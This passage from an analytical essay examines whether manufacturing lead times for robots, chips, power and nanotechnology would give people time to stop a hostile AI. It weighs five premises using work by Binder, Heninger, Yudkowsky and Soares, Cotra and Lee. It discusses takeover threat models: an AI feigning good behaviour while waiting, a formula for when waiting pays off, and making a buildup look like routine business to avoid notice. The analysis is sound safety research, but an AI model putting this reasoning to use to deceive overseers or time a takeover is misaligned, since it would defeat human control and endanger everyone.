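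Kokotajlo's schedule leaves about six months to go from a million robots a year to a billion, which means doubling output every 18 days. Robots building factories could not increase output that fast with any realistic build lag. Converting existing plants could be faster because companies could convert them all at the same time, but Tesla's experience in Fremont suggests that each line could take 18 months or more to reach full output.

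Weight is also a poor measure of how hard a robot is to make. At 22 reducers each, 840 million humanoids would need more than a thousand times as many reducers as the world now makes in a year. A reader of Todd's post made a similar objection, writing that factories usually wait for parts and that robots need far more precise assembly and calibration than cars. The reader expected the expansion to take 20 years. Several companies now build humanoids on production lines, so the reader's description of them as hand-built in laboratories is out of date, but the point about parts still holds.

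### Bottlenecks that money values can hide

Binder's tables count output in dollars, so a shortage of one specialized machine can go unnoticed in the total for a large industry. Chipmaking is the most obvious example. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of the expansion. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by starting more production earlier. He admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that his tables might hide a bottleneck.

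ASML's planned expansion of about 30% a year would double the output of EUV machines only every 2.6 years. An automated economy would invest far more, but it would first have to expand the companies that make the mirrors and lasers for these machines. It could also use older kinds of chip in many robots, since those chips are made without EUV machines.

Mining is also slow to expand. A critic of Forethought's note pointed out that a new mine takes about 2.6 years to build and bring into production, after years of exploration and planning. One of the note's authors replied that this does not limit the economy to one doubling every three years, because robots that double every year can start enough mines to multiply capacity by eight over that time. That works only if planners begin the mines long before the economy needs the ore, and pay for them while the economy is still small. According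 to Binder, the cost is manageable because mining accounts for only about 1% of output.

He considers oil the one resource that would run short. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

The energy needed to make solar panels could also limit growth. Another of Forethought's readers noted that a panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used in making it, and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself any faster. Compounding lowers the minimum doubling time to 0.69 times this payback time, or about eight months to 2.8 years, if the panels' entire output goes into making more panels. An economy could grow faster while it still had other sources of energy, and better panels would shorten the payback time.

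### Work that machines cannot yet do

All these models assume that machines can do every job needed to make more machines. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate under a wide range of assumptions. But Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that remain hard to automate, would restrain explosive growth.

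Binder answers that automation frees workers for the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

The argument depends on how much work people must still do and who can do it. If people still had to do half the work, output could only double before labour ran short. The freed workers would also need the right skills. A former office worker could quickly learn to carry parts, but perhaps not to repair a lithography machine. A task that needs very little labour can still hold up everything else if only a few thousand people know how to do it.

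In a post linking to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo says he thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. The model assumes full automation, so it can't be used to predict when, or whether, robots will be able to do all the work.

### Faster doublings later on

Better methods could shorten the doubling time further. Binder estimates that an automated economy could double every four to eight months using only methods that exist now or existed in the past. It would not need offices or driver's cabs, and could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If robot labour were cheap, it could also save capital by returning to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers and less machinery. Binder is most confident about removing things that only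 people need. His upper estimates for cheaper equipment are much weaker, because they come from the AI model Claude and aren't based on measurements.

Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robot makers gain experience, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the robot population, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. The population would grow 512-fold in just over five years, rather than the nine years it would take at a constant rate.

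Forethought thinks very small machines could eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, and they do not have to produce steel, chips or power stations. Their speed shows that some complex things can copy themselves quickly, but it is weak evidence of how fast an industrial economy could.

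## Does the argument from lead times hold?

Earlier sections put months or years between an AI's first order and a finished buildup. To conclude that this delay protects people from a hostile AI, one has to accept five premises:

1. The AI's plan needs more hardware, robots or power than it can already use.
2. The AI can get these only from industries like today's.
3. Those industries cannot deliver in less than months or years, whoever the buyer is.
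4. The AI cannot simply wait while people build the capacity for their own reasons.
5. People would notice a buildup that long and could stop it.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that the plan takes a minimum time. They do not show that anyone would use that time to stop it, so the stronger claim that lead times protect people also needs premises 4 and 5. If the AI can wait, people do the building themselves and have no reason to interrupt it. If it can't wait but nobody recognises what it is building, the delay only postpones the harm.

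The claim that lead times offer protection depends on all five premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be 33%. The claim about a minimum duration depends on only three of them, so its chance would be 51%. Even if a premise is false, the AI's plan could still fail for reasons unrelated to lead times.

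### Would the AI need anything new?

Premise 1 is doubtful for computing power, because the world already has tens of millions of AI chips. It is much stronger for physical labour, at least if the plan includes killing the people who now do the work.

Jeffrey Heninger made this case for the research group AI Impacts in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". Heninger agrees that people would lose in that case, but not that the AI would win, because killing everyone would destroy the system that keeps it running. People run the power stations, make the spare parts and build the GPUs, which he says last about five to seven years, and much of what chipmakers know exists only in engineers' heads.

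Heninger answers four objections:

- **The AI could work out how to do these jobs itself.** Heninger replies that it could not be confident without trying them. Robots with hands as good as a person's would not be enough, since most people have such hands and still find skilled work hard to learn.
- **The AI could practise first.** People would find that much easier to detect, in his view, than an AI's deception about its goals.
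- **The AI could enslave or persuade the people with the right skills.** It would need all the relevant people, who are spread around the world, and Heninger thinks that is much harder than winning over a small chosen group.
- **The AI might not care whether it survives.** An AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. But Heninger notes that some people do commit murder-suicide, so he does not dismiss the danger.

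A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long. The reader thought Heninger had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view and so had missed "obvious partial mitigations". A further comment suggested imagining a person with as much influence as AIs may soon have, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, and asking how that person could help an AI run without people.

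Such a person, for example a finance chief, could approve solar panels and batteries for a data centre, a large store of spare pumps and a few hundred maintenance robots, and could give ordinary business reasons for each. These purchases might extend an AI's survival from weeks to years without making it self-sufficient, and the AI could use those years to learn the remaining jobs.

Heninger's post also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. One reader there said that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would presumably have secured its independence first. If so, Heninger's argument is about what has to happen before such an attack and doesn't settle whether one could happen. Another reader worried about a weaker AI that could do enormous damage but couldn't foresee the consequences. Such an AI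 would discover its mistake only when it needed maintenance and no one was left to do it, so lead times offer no protection against it.

Taking power need not mean killing people, either. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes three outcomes:

| Outcome | Does the AI need its own robots and factories? |
|---|---|
| It kills everyone and soon stops running | No |
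| It rules over people, who keep doing the work | No |
| It kills everyone and keeps running | Yes |

A comment under another essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, suggests that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, while a very powerful AI could protect itself from people using less than a trillionth of its resources and so would gain almost nothing by killing them. The AIs with the strongest motive to kill would therefore be the least able to survive afterwards.

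An AI that ruled over people would still depend on them. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She would like researchers to measure this number and track it as it falls. Once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

Premise 1 is therefore sound for an AI that means to kill everyone and survive. It is weak for one that means to rule.

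### Could biology replace factories?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject premise 2. They expect that a superintelligent AI could bypass factories by building extremely small machines, and give their reasons in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They describe algae as "micron-wide, solar-powered, self-replicating factories" that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes inside every cell read genetic instructions and assemble whatever protein those instructions describe. Proteins can make other materials, such as bone and wood. An AI that could design proteins well enough might use them to make smaller and more precise tools, and eventually machines that put individual atoms in place.

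The engineer Eric Drexler analysed machines of this last kind in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Drexler's conservative calculations allow for tiny factories that double in number every hour and can join together to build things as large as power stations. At that rate, one gram of them would grow to a million tonnes in 40 doublings, or less than two days. Even at one doubling a day, it would take under six weeks if they did not run short of light or raw materials. Months-long waits for chips and turbines would hardly slow an AI that had such machines.

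The main question is how long they would take to invent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the engineering "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they do not expect testing to take very long. They call this their best guess, and the takeover scenario in their book does not depend on it.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay responding to Yudkowsky's earlier arguments, argues for a long delay. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time, but only because others have already studied every component on it. Nobody has a catalogue of well-understood parts for non-biological nanomachines. The AI could not simulate everything instead, because the exact equations are far too slow to solve for large systems, and the faster approximations have to be checked against experiments.

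Using existing biology would avoid some of these problems, since cells already copy themselves. But the AI would still have to get the cells to communicate with each other and with its computers. It also could not easily learn what it needed from experiments that looked harmless, because unrelated experiments produce no data about nanomachines. The essay concludes that an AI would need the help of top laboratories, and that people could delay the technology by years if they wanted to and the rest of the world cooperated a little.

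One reader replied to the essay by comparing this to protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, which some sceptics in 2008 doubted even a superintelligence could solve. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that is far from superintelligent, has since predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general. Another reader answered that AlphaFold 2 still makes errors, and that small errors would add up in a design that had to work the first time.

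The comparison is good evidence that AI can replace experiments where plenty of data exist. AlphaFold 2 learned from a database of proteins that scientists had already studied. An AI designing machines unlike anything in nature would have no such database, so it would probably have to run more experiments of its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would still have to wait for some things. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the ride to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes. They argue that an AI could also shorten the waiting by running many experiments at once, finding quicker tests, or building a device that works whichever of its theories is true.

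The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, with most of the genome mapped in the final two years. This shows that better methods can greatly speed up laboratory work, but the researchers needed about a decade to get those methods. An AI might need much less time.

Lee had a similar exchange with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He argued that a million fast-thinking AIs could design a rocket quickly, but someone would still have to build and test it, if only because a supplier might give the wrong specifications for a part. A reader pointed out that engineers do not build trial skyscrapers to see whether they collapse. The reader added that a hostile AI would only have to finish its tests before people could respond, not eliminate them.

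Almost nobody has tried to estimate how long that would take, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It quotes Cotra's claim that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology after "a year or two". Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs could improve very quickly once they automate AI research. But it says the claim also assumes that a shortage of very good researchers is the main obstacle to such technologies, which nobody has shown. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, state exactly what the AIs can do, and estimate how long development would take. Until someone does this for nanotechnology, we can't tell whether premise 2 would stay true for decades or become false within a year or two of superintelligence.

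### How low is the minimum?

If the AI has to use ordinary industry, the evidence for premise 3 is good. Even a buyer at the front of every queue would wait 18 to 22 weeks for the accelerators in the sample order.

The best objection is that an AI could design new products that are quicker to make than today's. Epoch AI knows of one public analysis of this kind, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. But solar power is a favourable case, since a solar farm consists of many copies of a few simple parts. Chips are much harder, and a design for chips that are quicker to make would itself need testing in a fab.

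The minimum time also depends on what the AI is trying to build. It is a few months for the sample order, but self-sufficiency would take much longer. Even if the number of robots doubled every four months, the fastest rate Binder considers possible with known methods, going from 100,000 robots to 100 million would take more than three years.

### Could the AI wait?

An AI that expects people to build robots, chips and power stations anyway may not need to build them in secret. It can behave well, do useful work and wait until it is running much of the economy.

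*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, is the best-known description of this strategy. In it, people build a robot economy for an AI they trust, and the AI then takes over. Cotra mentions it as an example of an AI manipulating people into providing its infrastructure. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expects so little resistance because competition between the United States and China would override normal safety concerns.

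In such a world, fabs would still take years to build and turbines would arrive late, but the companies and governments that ordered them would bear the cost, and nobody would try to stop the deliveries.

Waiting also weakens Heninger's reply about practice. He expected people to notice an AI that was learning to make chips or maintain a power grid. But if a chipmaker has put the AI in charge of its fab, the company will see the AI practising and welcome the results.

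Cotra describes how ordinary business could lead to this point in a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines three stages of automation for any industry:

- **Adequacy:** without people, the machines could still produce something, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

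She expects AI research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. The production of AI, including chips, power stations and the machines that make them, would follow. She thinks this would mainly require putting AI to work in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators, so lead times would affect when it happened. Once production reached supremacy, every country would depend on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

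A rational AI would compare the chance of success now with the chance later. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI tries to take over only if it sees a realistic chance of success. Suppose an attempt today has a 5% chance, and an attempt in five years, with millions of robots in use, has a 50% chance. Suppose also that the AI has a probability q each year of losing its opportunity, for example because its developer replaces it. Waiting is better if:

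(1 − q)^5 × 50% > 5%

This holds as long as q is below about 37%. If q is 20% a year, waiting gives the AI a 16% chance overall, three times its chance if it acts now. If q is 50% a year, waiting gives it less than a 2% chance, so it would do better to act immediately. The numbers are invented, but they show that even a large yearly risk might not make an AI hurry.

The risk to the AI could well be large. Developers replace their models often, and a new model might not share the old one's goals. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people could also build a rival superintelligence. Safety researchers might discover the AI's goals or change them. Premise 4 is most plausible for an AI that expects to lose its position soon, and least plausible for one whose successors would share its goals.

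Even a patient AI gives people time. The essay on nanobots argues that an AI that cannot yet replace people has reason to pursue safe short-term goals, and that researchers can keep studying and improving it in the meantime. People's safety would then depend on that research, because there would be no suspicious construction site to find.

### What would a buildup reveal?

Lee has defended premise 5 in comments on Understanding AI. He imagined an AI that wanted to build an army of killer robots and had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers. He argued that local authorities would ask what its factory was for, and that workers would realise what they were making and some would report it. If the AI built on a remote island, it would need ports and airports first, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make a lot of light weapons, but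 not the heavy equipment for a global war. Lee concluded that anyone other than a government who tried this would "get noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat".

He was describing a buildup with an obviously hostile product. The sample order would look quite different to the people who handled it:

| Item | Size compared with the market | What suppliers would see |
|---|---|---|
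| 100,000 accelerators | 2% to 4% of a month's 3 nm wafers at TSMC | A fairly large data-centre customer |
| 100,000 humanoids | More than the 60,000 projected for the whole world in 2026 | By far the largest robot order ever |
| 200 megawatts of turbines | Less than four days of GE Vernova's planned output | A routine power project |

Only the robot order would attract much attention, and it would stand out less every year. If the world makes 5 to 10 million humanoids in 2030, the same order would be 1% to 2% of that year's output. A buyer could also split the order between several companies.

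Very large projects are hard to hide. Outsiders counted the turbines at xAI's Memphis data centre from aerial photographs, and an order for 10 gigawatts of turbines would take up half a year of GE Vernova's planned output. But people can only learn from such photographs how much electricity a site can produce, not the goals of the AI that will use it. Inspectors could check every rack in a data centre and find only what its owner had ordered. When the buildup resembles ordinary business, the useful evidence is the AI's behaviour, such as attempts to reserve hardware for itself or to keep people away from the controls.

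A biological route would produce even fewer visible signs. On a podcast (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*), Yudkowsky describes people carrying out the steps that lead to tiny factories, after which the AI no longer needs those people. He adds that this "need not be advertised to the world at large". According to the essay on nanobots, however, the work would involve years of specialised experiments at leading laboratories, whose staff would know they were working on nanotechnology.

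Premise 5 also requires that people can stop what they notice. In Lee's example, the government can simply close the factory. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* describes a case in which the government would be on the AI's side. The AI first gains control of one country through a human leader who follows its advice. It then spends about a year building robots there, underground where possible, with chip fabs as the main difficulty. Other countries might have to go to war to stop it. According to the essay, the robot industry would have to grow until it was comparable to the world economy, and hiding it could be difficult. One year also looks far too short, since TSMC needs three to five years to build a fab and bring it to full production.

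Lee himself limits the premise by agreeing that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He was responding to a reader who described a future in which AIs gradually take over communications, weapons and companies. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure. That would preserve people's ability to stop a buildup, but companies and armies have strong reasons not to keep it out.

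### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

They agree that an AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive without people, so they do not disagree about premise 1 in the case of extinction. Most of the gap between their forecasts comes from the next three premises:

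| Premise | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| 2: only industries like today's | AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines before it has enough robots | Possible, but might take decades |
| 3: no faster than months or years | Better software could make robots useful soon, and AI could learn the missing skills | Robots also need better hands, longer lives and cheaper repairs, then 10 to 20 years of scaling up |
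| 4: people will not build it first | Companies will race to automate everything that goes into AI | Companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest |

The last row matters most for how far automation goes. Lee expects companies to keep pairing specialised machines with people. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine. Across the economy, such jobs might occupy millions of people or more. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, answer questions and program together.

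Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch. Cotra would look at how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoids factories make, and whether robots get better at unfamiliar tasks. Lee would look at how many robots there are, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He says rapid growth in humanoids would suggest he is wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Humanoid shipments grew rapidly in 2026, which supports Cotra's view but does not resolve Lee's doubts about durability.

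Neither forecast gives the date by which an AI could take power. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes people would refuse. Cotra also thinks an AI could take over before it is self-sufficient, and says developers should take precautions before then.
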